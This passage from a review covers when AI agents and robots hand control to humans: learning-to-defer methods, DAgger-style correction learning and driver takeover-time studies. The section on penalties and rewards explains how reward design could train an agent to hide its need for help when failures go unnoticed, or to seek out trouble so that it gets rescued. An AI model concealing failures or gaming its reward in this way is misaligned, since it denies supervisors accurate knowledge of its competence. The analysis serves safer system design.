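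| Immediate reward only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Sequential | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

The sequential method beat the expert alone in three of the four tests, and in the first HIV case their results were too close to tell apart. It could beat the expert because the expert was not better than the policy everywhere. Looking ahead added almost nothing in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of treatment appear quickly. A version that wrongly assumed patients respond the same way throughout deferred at every step in both the artificial and diabetes tests, which used up a lot of the expert's time. In the diabetes test, the expert was a program standing in for a clinician.

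### Learning to yield control without meeting the expert

Joshi and colleagues have records of what the expert does, but YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), a set of simulated tasks from Danesh and colleagues, provides none. The agent, called the *novice*, has mastered its training tasks and must use only those tasks to learn when to switch control.

Three of the 19 environments are grid mazes with doors and obstacles, eleven are video games with randomly generated levels, and five involve a simulated arm that follows written instructions. The test versions might have a larger maze, a harder level or blocks of different colours. In the mazes and games, the experts are networks trained on the test tasks. For the arm, they are hand-written programs that know the solution. An agent's score at each step is

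$$R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R,$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for the action and the agent pays the second part only while the expert is in control. $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The benchmark combines the results over this range, because users will value the expert's time differently.

Learning a rule here involves proposing candidates and then choosing one without seeing the test. Danesh and colleagues choose by simulating the test with what the agent already has. They train a *weakened novice* on only a few of the training tasks, so that it does badly on the rest. In the simulation, the weakened novice stands in for the agent, the real novice for the expert, and the training tasks for the unfamiliar ones. They then use the rule that best coordinates this pair in the real test. To decide how weak to make the weakened novice, the designer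 must know how badly the real novice does on the test tasks.

The simplest baselines always use the expert, never do, or toss a coin at every step. Another calls the expert at random with a tuned probability. Five more compute a confidence score from the novice's output, such as the highest probability or the gap between the top two, and defer when the score falls below a threshold. Deep SVDD, which detects unfamiliar inputs, learns to map familiar observations into a small sphere and defers when an observation lands outside it. For comparison, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a near-optimal rule with full access to the expert and the test tasks.

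Methods that used the staged validation came first in 14 of the 19 environments. That figure somewhat overstates how well the validation works, because the researchers had left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weakened novice, and the validation had worked poorly in many of those. No single method came first in more than three environments. Calling the expert at random, with a tuned probability, was among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. Confidence scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments.

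To find the bottleneck, Danesh and colleagues replaced first one half of the procedure and then the other, generating candidate rules and validating them, with a version that had access to the test. Perfect validation made little difference except in two games, while better candidates improved results substantially in ten environments. The main problem is therefore that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule, however carefully the threshold is chosen. The near-optimal rule worked better in 15 environments when its inputs included the raw observations than when it used only the novice's internal features or output probabilities, so an agent trained only to do a task may not learn much about when it needs help.

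### Experts who get tired, improve or leave

An expert's reliability also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They replace $e(x)$ with $e_t(x)$, the chance that the expert is right about this case at step $t$ of a session. A recurrent network estimates it from the input and from whether the expert's last checked answer was right. The network receives a new result only after a deferral.

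On CIFAR-10, this raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with a simulated expert whose accuracy followed that of a real annotator, including a sharp late decline. With simulated experts based on two steadier annotators, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest.

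Without any feedback about the expert, accuracy for the annotator with the sharp decline was still 93.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning the usual pattern over a session, and feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern. A system that rarely defers may also fail to detect that a tired expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

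Handing over a case can itself wear the expert out. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model the accuracy of a person who has already handled $n$ cases as

$$w(n)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)(n/n_1)^2 & n\le n_1\\[4pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_2)}} & n>n_1.\end{cases}$$

The person's accuracy rises from $w_0$ to a peak over the first $n_1$ cases, then declines towards $w_{\text{base}}$, falling fastest around case $n_2$. With one of the paper's sets of values and a session of 100 steps, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five cases, and falls to about 73% after 60. Each deferral moves the person one case along this curve, so it can make sense for the machine to keep a case the person would handle slightly better and save the person for a harder one later.

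Zhang and colleagues train the deferral rule by reinforcement learning, with upper and lower limits on how much the human does and a penalty that grows during training whenever the rule goes outside them. On four image datasets, the rule was generally more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of cases the human took. The humans were simulated. Their performance followed the same family of curves in training and testing, and they never recovered from fatigue within a session. In the model, people also tire only from the cases they handle, which suits a radiologist better than a driver, who can become drowsy from having nothing to do.

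*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the set of available experts changes from round to round and the system learns only whether the option it chose was right. The system usually takes the option that looks best but sometimes picks one at random to learn about the others. Under the paper's assumptions, its average gap to the best fixed rule shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, cutting this bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds. Random choices that are acceptable when sorting photos would be too dangerous for a car in traffic.

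The environment may change as well as the expert. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single deferral rule can handle this, so they switch between rules depending on how uncertain the system is. They report better results than earlier methods in fraud detection, including when few human decisions are available and reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases.

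### Correcting an answer instead of obeying it

The methods described so far use the expert's answer unchanged. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out that a biased expert can still be informative. Suppose the true value is either 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, and the machine predicts 0. Its squared error is 0.09. An expert who always answers 0.3 too high also has a squared error of 0.09, so the answer isn't worth any fee if used unchanged, but subtracting 0.3 makes it exact.

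The system predicts $m+\Delta(m-b)$, where $m$ is the expert's answer, $b$ is the machine's own prediction and $\Delta$ is a correction learned from past answers. It must choose the correction before it sees the expert's answer. Early on, poor corrections can make a useful expert look worthless. If the system then stops asking that expert, it never gets the data to improve the corrections. The algorithm therefore allows for errors from corrections it is still learning, and gives a bonus to experts whose corrected answers might still prove good.

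On one artificial and three weather datasets, the method had a lower total of squared error and fees than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged. For one weather station, its total was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best of the others. A simpler way of choosing experts did equally well on three of the four datasets when given the same corrections, so most of the gain seems to come from the corrections.

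Learned corrections to an operator's input suit advice better than commands. A robot could reasonably adjust the distances given by an operator who always overestimates them, but correcting a "stop" command would defeat the purpose of having an operator who can stop the robot.

### What changes when the machine is moving

None of these experiments had a person take control of a moving machine, and several of their assumptions would fail there.

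The expert answers at once in all of them, but asking a driver is worthwhile only if the driver is likely enough to be ready in time. The training data for a deferral rule should therefore include how long people took to respond and when they did not respond. The recurrent network of Mou and colleagues could in principle use recent response times as well as recent mistakes.

A handover also changes the situation. A car that requests a takeover may slow down, and its driver has to look up, find the controls and work out what is happening. Estimating $e(x)$ from records of the same person driving normally would make it too high, because that person already knew what was around the car. Montreuil and colleagues explicitly assume that asking the expert does not affect the outcome, just as buying a forecast does not affect the weather. Joshi and colleagues and Danesh and colleagues let actions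 affect what comes next, but in their work control passes instantly between the agent and the expert.

The biggest practical obstacle may be the training data. Mozannar and Sontag's loss requires the expert's decision on every training case, including the easy ones. An annotator can label a photograph in seconds, but to record what a person would do with a robot, that person has to operate it. It is also harder to judge whether the decision was right. Several movements may be equally good, and once a person has taken over, nobody knows whether the robot would have failed. The records that are easiest to collect come from people who step in while a robot is working, but they cover only the moments when someone chose to intervene.

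## How do robots learn from the moments when people step in?

When a person takes over from a robot, the recording shows what to do in a situation the robot was handling badly. Engineers can use these recordings to improve the robot's policy so that it needs less help later. How much the robot learns depends on when the person steps in and on how training treats the request for help.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

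The simplest way to teach a robot is *behaviour cloning*, in which people demonstrate a task and the robot learns to predict what they did in each recorded situation. Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from one. If the robot's gripper drifts a centimetre off course, the robot faces a situation slightly unlike the recorded ones, so it makes a larger error and drifts further.

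Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never gets back on course. It would spend an average of about 11 steps off course in a 50-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, so doubling the task's length more than triples the number of steps off course. A robot that recovered immediately would average one step off course in the 100-step task.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, supplies the missing examples. The robot runs its own policy, and an expert gives the right action for the situations the robot reaches. Engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. In theory, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

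Corrections can improve a robot's policy more than an equal amount of extra demonstration data. *DreamVLA* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on four tasks, with a program as the expert. Three rounds of DAgger raised average success from 27.5% to about 50%. A policy trained on the same total number of runs, all ordinary expert demonstrations, reached only 28%. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) found the same advantage on four robot-hand tasks with human operators, who started each correction from a saved moment just before the failure.

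### Who decides when to take over

In the original DAgger, the robot often doesn't carry out the expert's action, so the expert can't see its effect and adjust. HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, lets the person take full control, but someone has to watch all the time, which becomes impractical with several robots. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compares a robot-gated method, in which the robot decides when to ask for help, with three earlier ones, SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger.

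| Method | What triggers a takeover |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The human's judgement |
| SafeDAgger | A prediction that the robot's action will differ from the supervisor's |
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement among several trained policies |
| LazyDAgger | The same prediction as SafeDAgger, with a stricter test for returning control, so that takeovers are longer and fewer |
| ThriftyDAgger | An unfamiliar situation or a low estimated chance of success |

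Hoque and colleagues argue that the earlier triggers don't account for how much an error matters or how difficult a step is. A difference between the robot's action and its supervisor's can be harmless while the gripper moves through empty space but ruin the task during a grasp. A narrow opening can also be difficult for the robot even when it is familiar.

### ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the disagreement within an ensemble of policies, each trained on a different random sample of the supervisor's data. It measures risk as

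$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{k}].$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps until the robot succeeds after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A run that never succeeds contributes zero. $Q$ is therefore lower when failure is more likely or the goal is farther away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, certain success in 50 steps gets the same score as a 61% chance of immediate success. This makes $Q$ a poor estimate of competence on its own, though it can still help rank situations.

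The robot calls the supervisor if

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a_r) > \beta_h,$$

and takes control back only if

$$\lVert a_r - a_h\rVert^2 < \delta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a_r) < \beta_r.$$

While the human is in control, the robot can compare its proposed action $a_r$ with the human's action $a_h$, so it no longer needs to infer whether a situation is unfamiliar from disagreement among policies. Setting $\beta_r$ below $\beta_h$ stops control from switching repeatedly between human and robot.

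The supervisor chooses a budget, such as requests at 1% of steps. The algorithm then sets the novelty threshold $\delta_h$ and the risk threshold $\beta_h$ so that each is exceeded in 1% of the situations the robot has visited. For returning control, it sets $\beta_r$ at the median risk and $\delta_r$ at the average difference between the robot's actions and the supervisor's. In one test, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, each near its target, so together they used almost twice the budget.

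A percentile threshold also has no fixed standard of safety. It picks out the worst 1% of situations even if the robot handles them well. If the robot moves somewhere much harder and the algorithm recalculates the thresholds there, the number of requests falls back towards the budget, however much help the robot needs.

Hoque and colleagues first tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the arm succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. But its supervisor had supplied about 44 actions per successful training run, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, so part of the advantage may come from having more human data. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around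 pegs, the two methods required similar human effort and the gap was smaller, with ThriftyDAgger succeeding in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

In the 2021 user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots throughout instead. The table gives averages for a session of 350 steps.

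| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger completed 80% more tasks than the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. People who did nothing but watch three robots still got only about half as much done, which fits what Crockett and colleagues later found with one robot in a maze. The study had ten participants, which is also the median for the user studies reviewed by Hagenow and colleagues. It is best treated as early evidence for robot-gated control, since the policies were small and received the ring's exact position instead of having to find it with a camera.

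### The right moment to take over

A takeover that rescues the robot may still provide poor training data. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had an expert program take over at six different points while a simulated robot worked with a drawer and an object in an unfamiliar pose, and they trained on the same number of expert actions each time. The retrained robot succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% when it had taken over at step 80. If the expert takes over too early, the data fills with movements the robot already performs well, and if it takes over too late, the recording starts after the robot has gone off course.

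Their system adjusts its threshold after each takeover. If the expert's first move undoes what the robot just did, the robot asks for help earlier next time. If the robot would have made the same move as the expert, it asks later. This method produced the best retrained policy in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. In the human-gated comparison, a program also stood in for the human and took over only after a preset sign of failure. The simulations therefore do not show that the robot chooses better moments than an attentive person would.

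Real supervisors often step in late, though. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes control just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. In a simulated humanoid task with equal amounts of expert data, training with HG-DAgger led to an average reward of 4,165 when interventions were prompt and 3,343 when they were late.

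In one method, supervisors rate how late each intervention was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they failed to prevent. The system compares stretches of driving that led to interventions with stretches that didn't, and learns a penalty for each action. The policy then learns to copy the expert and avoid actions with high penalties. With human supervisors in a simple motorway simulator, 34% of test drives ended in a crash or a departure from the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and an intersection (40% against 45%).

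When people step in late, it is partly because of what they look for. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks. They stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, rather than in response to single bad actions. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that many participants waited until the end of the task, when little of it remained to correct. According to *MILE* (Korkmaz and Biyik, 2025), the decision to intervene depends on what people expect the robot to do next, how bad the result would be and how much effort intervening takes.

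People also differ in how soon they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced operators gave a robot more time to recover on its own than novices did. One participant of intermediate skill waited 10 to 20 seconds whenever the robot got stuck against a wall. The same pause would therefore count as a failure under one supervisor and as normal behaviour under another. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) dealt with this by setting rules for when to intervene and using a single operator for all the training. This makes an experiment more consistent, but robots used in many homes or factories will have many supervisors.

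Corrections are also often poor demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that after a correcting action, the robot needed 3.2 times as many steps to finish as it would after the best action, compared with 1.9 times after an action from an ordinary human demonstration. Nearly a third of the interventions moved the robot further from its goal. *BEE* (2026) found that people's corrections are consistent along some directions of movement and variable along others, so its method keeps the policy close to the corrections only where they are consistent. The method averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for the better of two other reinforcement-learning methods.

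### Gains in large robot policies

Corrections now improve large vision-language-action models on tasks that take minutes. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), three rounds of DAgger raised success at folding clothes from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. Adding demonstrations alone also raised success in that project, from 34% with 30 hours of data to 84% with 120 hours.

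*Pixel-UMI* (2026) started with a policy that completed an average of 7% of the work when folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Two rounds of corrections raised this to 80%. Training only on the human's part of each corrected run gave 70%, so the robot's own part was worth keeping. Each round got the robot further through the task, so people could then correct mistakes that came later.

$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. A second network estimates how long the robot will take to finish, and these estimates are used to label each action good or bad, depending on whether it was better or worse than usual. Human corrections are always labeled good. The policy trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot is working, the policy is given the "good" label so that it produces good actions. On espresso making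 and varied laundry, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved failures.

Some of those gains came without people stepping in. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot trained without corrections and still completed 50% more tasks per hour. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes, because interrupting a robot is disruptive and even experts don't correct it consistently. Corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

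Training robots this way takes a lot of human time. For box assembly, the team collected 600 unassisted runs and 360 runs with interventions in each of two rounds. If every run with interventions lasted the full ten minutes allowed for success, supervising those runs across both rounds would take 120 hours. People also had to judge outcomes and reset the scene.

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the share of training steps under human control. Their method completed 50% of attempts to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, and people controlled 18% of the steps during training. A method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning completed none, and people controlled 25% of its training steps. In pouring coffee beans, their method succeeded in 70% of attempts with 11% of training steps under human control, compared with 30% and 24% for the other method. These shares understate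 the labour, because the supervisor also has to watch the steps the robot controls. *ALOE* (2026) reports that interventions are frequent in early rounds and become rarer as the policy improves, but a person still monitors each run.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

People's responses can also teach an agent how closely they need to supervise it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe an agent that chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy:

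- no autonomy, where a human performs the action
- verified autonomy, where the agent needs approval first
- supervised autonomy, where a human watches and can override it
- unsupervised autonomy.

The agent records approvals, refusals and overrides, and estimates how likely each is in a given situation. It then plans the route to its goal with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for using people's time. For example, suppose the penalty is 3 for asking for approval, 1 for having someone watch and another 10 for each override. If people override 5% of attempts at a manoeuvre, supervised autonomy has an average penalty of 1.5, so the agent should use it. If they override 30%, the average rises to 4, and asking first is better as long as refusals add little to its penalty of 3.

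An agent that has never tried a higher level of autonomy has no data about it. Basich and colleagues let the agent experiment, but it must get a human's permission before trying a level that its current limits forbid. They tested this on simulated delivery and driving tasks and integrated it with a prototype automated vehicle. Their model leaves out the process of transferring control, which can take time.

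A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), defines competence as the optimal level of autonomy given how the human actually responds. This differs from the probability of success, because a capable robot has low competence if its supervisor is nervous, and a poor one may have high competence if its supervisor approves everything. The robot learns what people will permit, which is a good guide to its ability only if they judge that ability well.

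### When the robot cannot undo its mistake

A robot that practises alone may knock an object off the table and then spend hours reaching for it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) call such states *irreversible*. Unlike the catastrophes discussed earlier, these states can sometimes be repaired by a person putting the object back.

One agent learns from a reward that penalises irreversible states. It doesn't know in advance which states these are, so it trains a classifier on a person's labels and asks for help when it appears to be stuck. The person can label a recording quickly because the robot, once stuck, stays stuck until someone helps. Checking the middle of the recording therefore rules out half of it, and about ten checks are enough to find when the robot got stuck in 1,000 steps.

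The agent still enters some irreversible states while it learns to recognise them, which is acceptable if it drops a block but not if it injures someone.

### Penalties and rewards for needing help

A penalty for asking is reasonable if it matches the value of the human's time and if training also penalises every failure. Problems start when some failures go unnoticed. Suppose apparent success earns 1, a noticed failure earns 0, asking subtracts 0.1 and the human always succeeds. An agent that would fail with probability $p$ earns 0.9 by asking and, on average, $1-pd$ by carrying on, where $d$ is the share of failures that someone notices. Asking earns more only if $pd > 0.1$.

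If people notice every failure, the agent should ask for help once its chance of failing is above 10%. If they notice half, the threshold rises to 20%, and if they notice one in ten, the agent never gains by asking. Training would then produce an agent that conceals its need for help without intending to deceive anyone.

Penalising the moments before an intervention can cause a similar problem, as it did with an earlier method called EIL, which also treats the absence of an intervention as a sign that the robot is acting acceptably. Zhu, Meger and Dudek tested EIL in their motorway simulator, where supervisors often reacted late. It drove faster than the other methods they compared, but all of its test drives ended with the car crashing or leaving the road. EIL had counted much of the dangerous driving as good because nobody had stepped in yet.

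Rewarding help creates the opposite problem. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus $b$ to steps where a human is in control, to steer the robot towards what people showed it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step includes the expected value of the steps after it, so the bonus also raises the value of the steps before the takeover. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the step before the takeover gains 0.45 and the one before that gains 0.405. The robot was failing during those steps, so it can learn to value getting into trouble and being rescued. In a small grid world, a robot trained this way got stuck instead of reaching its goal, and in simulated arm tasks larger bonuses led to worse performance.

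Their solution uses two value estimates with different training targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow r + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{bonus}} \leftarrow r + b + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The policy follows $Q_{\text{bonus}}$, but the value of the next step always comes from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonus. The bonus therefore raises the value of the human's actions without raising the value of the mistakes that led to them. Performance stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The robot could not request help in these experiments, so the results show how dependence could arise in training but do not show that robots learn to ask for help needlessly.

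ThriftyDAgger avoids both incentives because its policy learns only to imitate the supervisor, while a separate rule determines when to ask for help. Engineers can apply the same separation to other agents by training the competence estimate on actual outcomes with the Brier score and including the penalty for asking only in the decision rule. Training on outcomes still requires people to notice failures, and a takeover hides whether the robot would have succeeded alone. Zhao, Li and colleagues partly address this second problem by comparing the robot's proposed actions with the expert's just after a takeover. Agreement suggests that the request was unnecessary or too early, though a robot that matches the expert for a few movements may still fail later.

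## How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

In experiments, drivers take an average of about 2.7 seconds to steer, brake or press a button after a takeover request. This average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, which determines the chance that a human is ready in time. It also doesn't show whether drivers understand the traffic around them once they have control, which affects how likely they are to fail.

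### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading when the car asks for help has to:

1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
3. put down the book and reach for the wheel and pedals
4. work out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is
5. decide what to do
6. steer or brake.

These steps overlap, and their order varies. If pressing a button switches off the automation, a driver can have control of the car before completing the fourth step.

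Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed several of these actions on a Swedish test track. The car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat drove it with a steering wheel and pedals that the participants could not see. The request to take over was a tone and the words "Autopilot ending" on the dashboard. To take control, participants had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. The table shows averages for the 17 drivers who got the request nine seconds before the car would reach a stationary object.

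| Action | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First glance at the dashboard | 0.8 s |
| First hand on the wheel | 2.7 s |
| First glance at the road ahead | 3.4 s |
| Automation off | 4.4 s |
| Eyes on the road from then on | 5.7 s |

On average, drivers had a hand on the wheel before they looked at the road, and they did not stop looking away until more than a second after they took control.

In real traffic, attention took longer to recover. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, recorded where 30 people looked while using the same kind of car on public roads in Gothenburg. The car drove for four to six minutes at a time and then gave the driver six seconds to take over. People looked at the road about 75% of the time when they drove themselves and 41% when the car drove. At the moment of the request,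 37% of glances were on the road. One second later, 8% were, because most people had turned to the dashboard. Attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal, and a car at 80 km/h covers about 330 metres in that time.

The dashboard may have caused part of this delay, because it showed a shrinking bar for the time left and two more bars while the driver pressed the buttons. The drivers also had no hazard ahead to make them look up. Even so, a hand on the wheel shows only that a driver can steer.

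Even drivers who are looking at the road may not understand that they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers on test tracks supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers who had received instructions about the system's limits or reminders to pay attention, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object. According to Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it. They had seen the hazard but realised too late, or not at all, that they had to act.

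### What makes takeovers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, taken from different conditions in these studies, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which the request started a 60-second countdown.

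Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They first compared conditions within the same study, such as driving with and without a phone in hand, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. They also looked for correlations across all the studies. This uses more data, but an effect attributed to one difference between studies may come from another. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that combines both kinds of comparison to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant. The table gives results from the first analysis.

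| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

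The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal are less certain, because each comes from five or fewer studies.

All three analyses agreed on the effects of time budgets and handheld devices. In the statistical model, an urgent takeover with an audible request takes an average of 2.15 seconds when the driver is watching a mounted screen and doesn't have to account for other traffic. Holding the device alone raises the average to 2.71 seconds, and having to account for other traffic alone raises it to 2.58. The effects multiply in this model, so both together would raise the average to about 3.25 seconds.

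Handheld devices slow takeovers so much because drivers can take longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request. Another meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance*, also found slower takeovers after activities that occupy the hands, block the view of the road, or require a different kind of thinking from driving.

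A visual signal alone works poorly because someone looking at a phone can miss it. Once a request includes sound or vibration, further refinements don't seem to make drivers take over much faster. For example, signals that showed where the hazard was did not speed up takeovers, although they might still help drivers choose the right response. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preparing and training drivers would achieve more than inventing new signals.

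How a driver switches off the automation also affects the takeover. In *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025) had 30 people take over in a simulator by using the pedals, turning the wheel or pressing a button. When two crashed vehicles appeared five seconds ahead, the pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, while the button gave the slowest and left the smallest margin before a collision. Only ten people tried each method in this emergency. A button does protect against switching off the automation by accident, which is why Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza used one.

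Age had no consistent effect on takeovers, even in studies that compared people aged about 20 with those aged about 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may make up for it by taking over promptly even when they have time to wait.

Researchers still disagree about some factors, such as traffic. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies and found that drivers take over faster in heavier traffic, according to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens. They suggest that traffic keeps drivers more alert. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over more slowly in heavier traffic, and suggest that they need time to check around them. Both explanations could be true, since traffic before the request may keep drivers alert, while traffic at the moment of takeover gives them more to check.

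### The slowest drivers

Average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how early to ask a driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that a safe time budget can't be determined from their results. The averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who never reacted.

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and they vary more in conditions where the average is higher. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists a group of older drivers who were reading before the request and took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for response times, one driver in 20 would need more than about 7.8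 seconds and one in 100 more than about 10.3. Allowing seven seconds, well above the average, would still be too short for several drivers in every hundred.

In the test-track experiment, sixteen drivers got their request 18 seconds before the object and took an average of 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, but three of them needed ten seconds or more. Two of the three had trouble with the buttons. The third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. With the nine-second request, all three would probably have responded too late or crashed. UN rules would also have allowed the car to start a minimal risk manoeuvre by the time they responded, since it may do so ten seconds after the request.

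Ordinary handovers, such as leaving a motorway, are slower still because nothing forces the driver to hurry. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, tested such handovers in a simulator with 26 people driving at 70 mph, with and without another task. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that drivers without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they are doing. Stanton argues that designers should plan for the full range of response times instead of the mean or median, in the University of Southampton statement *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

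### Why more time gives slower but better takeovers

Drivers with more time take longer to respond, and usually respond better. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) shows how both can happen. In a BMW simulator, 32 people rode along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers told them that the automated system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal an accident blocking the lane, and a tone sounded at the same moment. Half of the participants had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same road manually, with no warning.

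| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first steering or braking | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving manually | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over instead of five began acting about 0.8 seconds later, which left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. They braked less and more often simply changed lanes. In the five-second group, three people stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

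Drivers who took over from automation with seven seconds' warning had slightly more time left for the manoeuvre than manual drivers with five, but they drove less smoothly, with about twice the peak acceleration. The manual drivers already knew the road and traffic around them. However, the groups were small, with only five manual drivers in the five-second condition, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups could easily have been due to chance.

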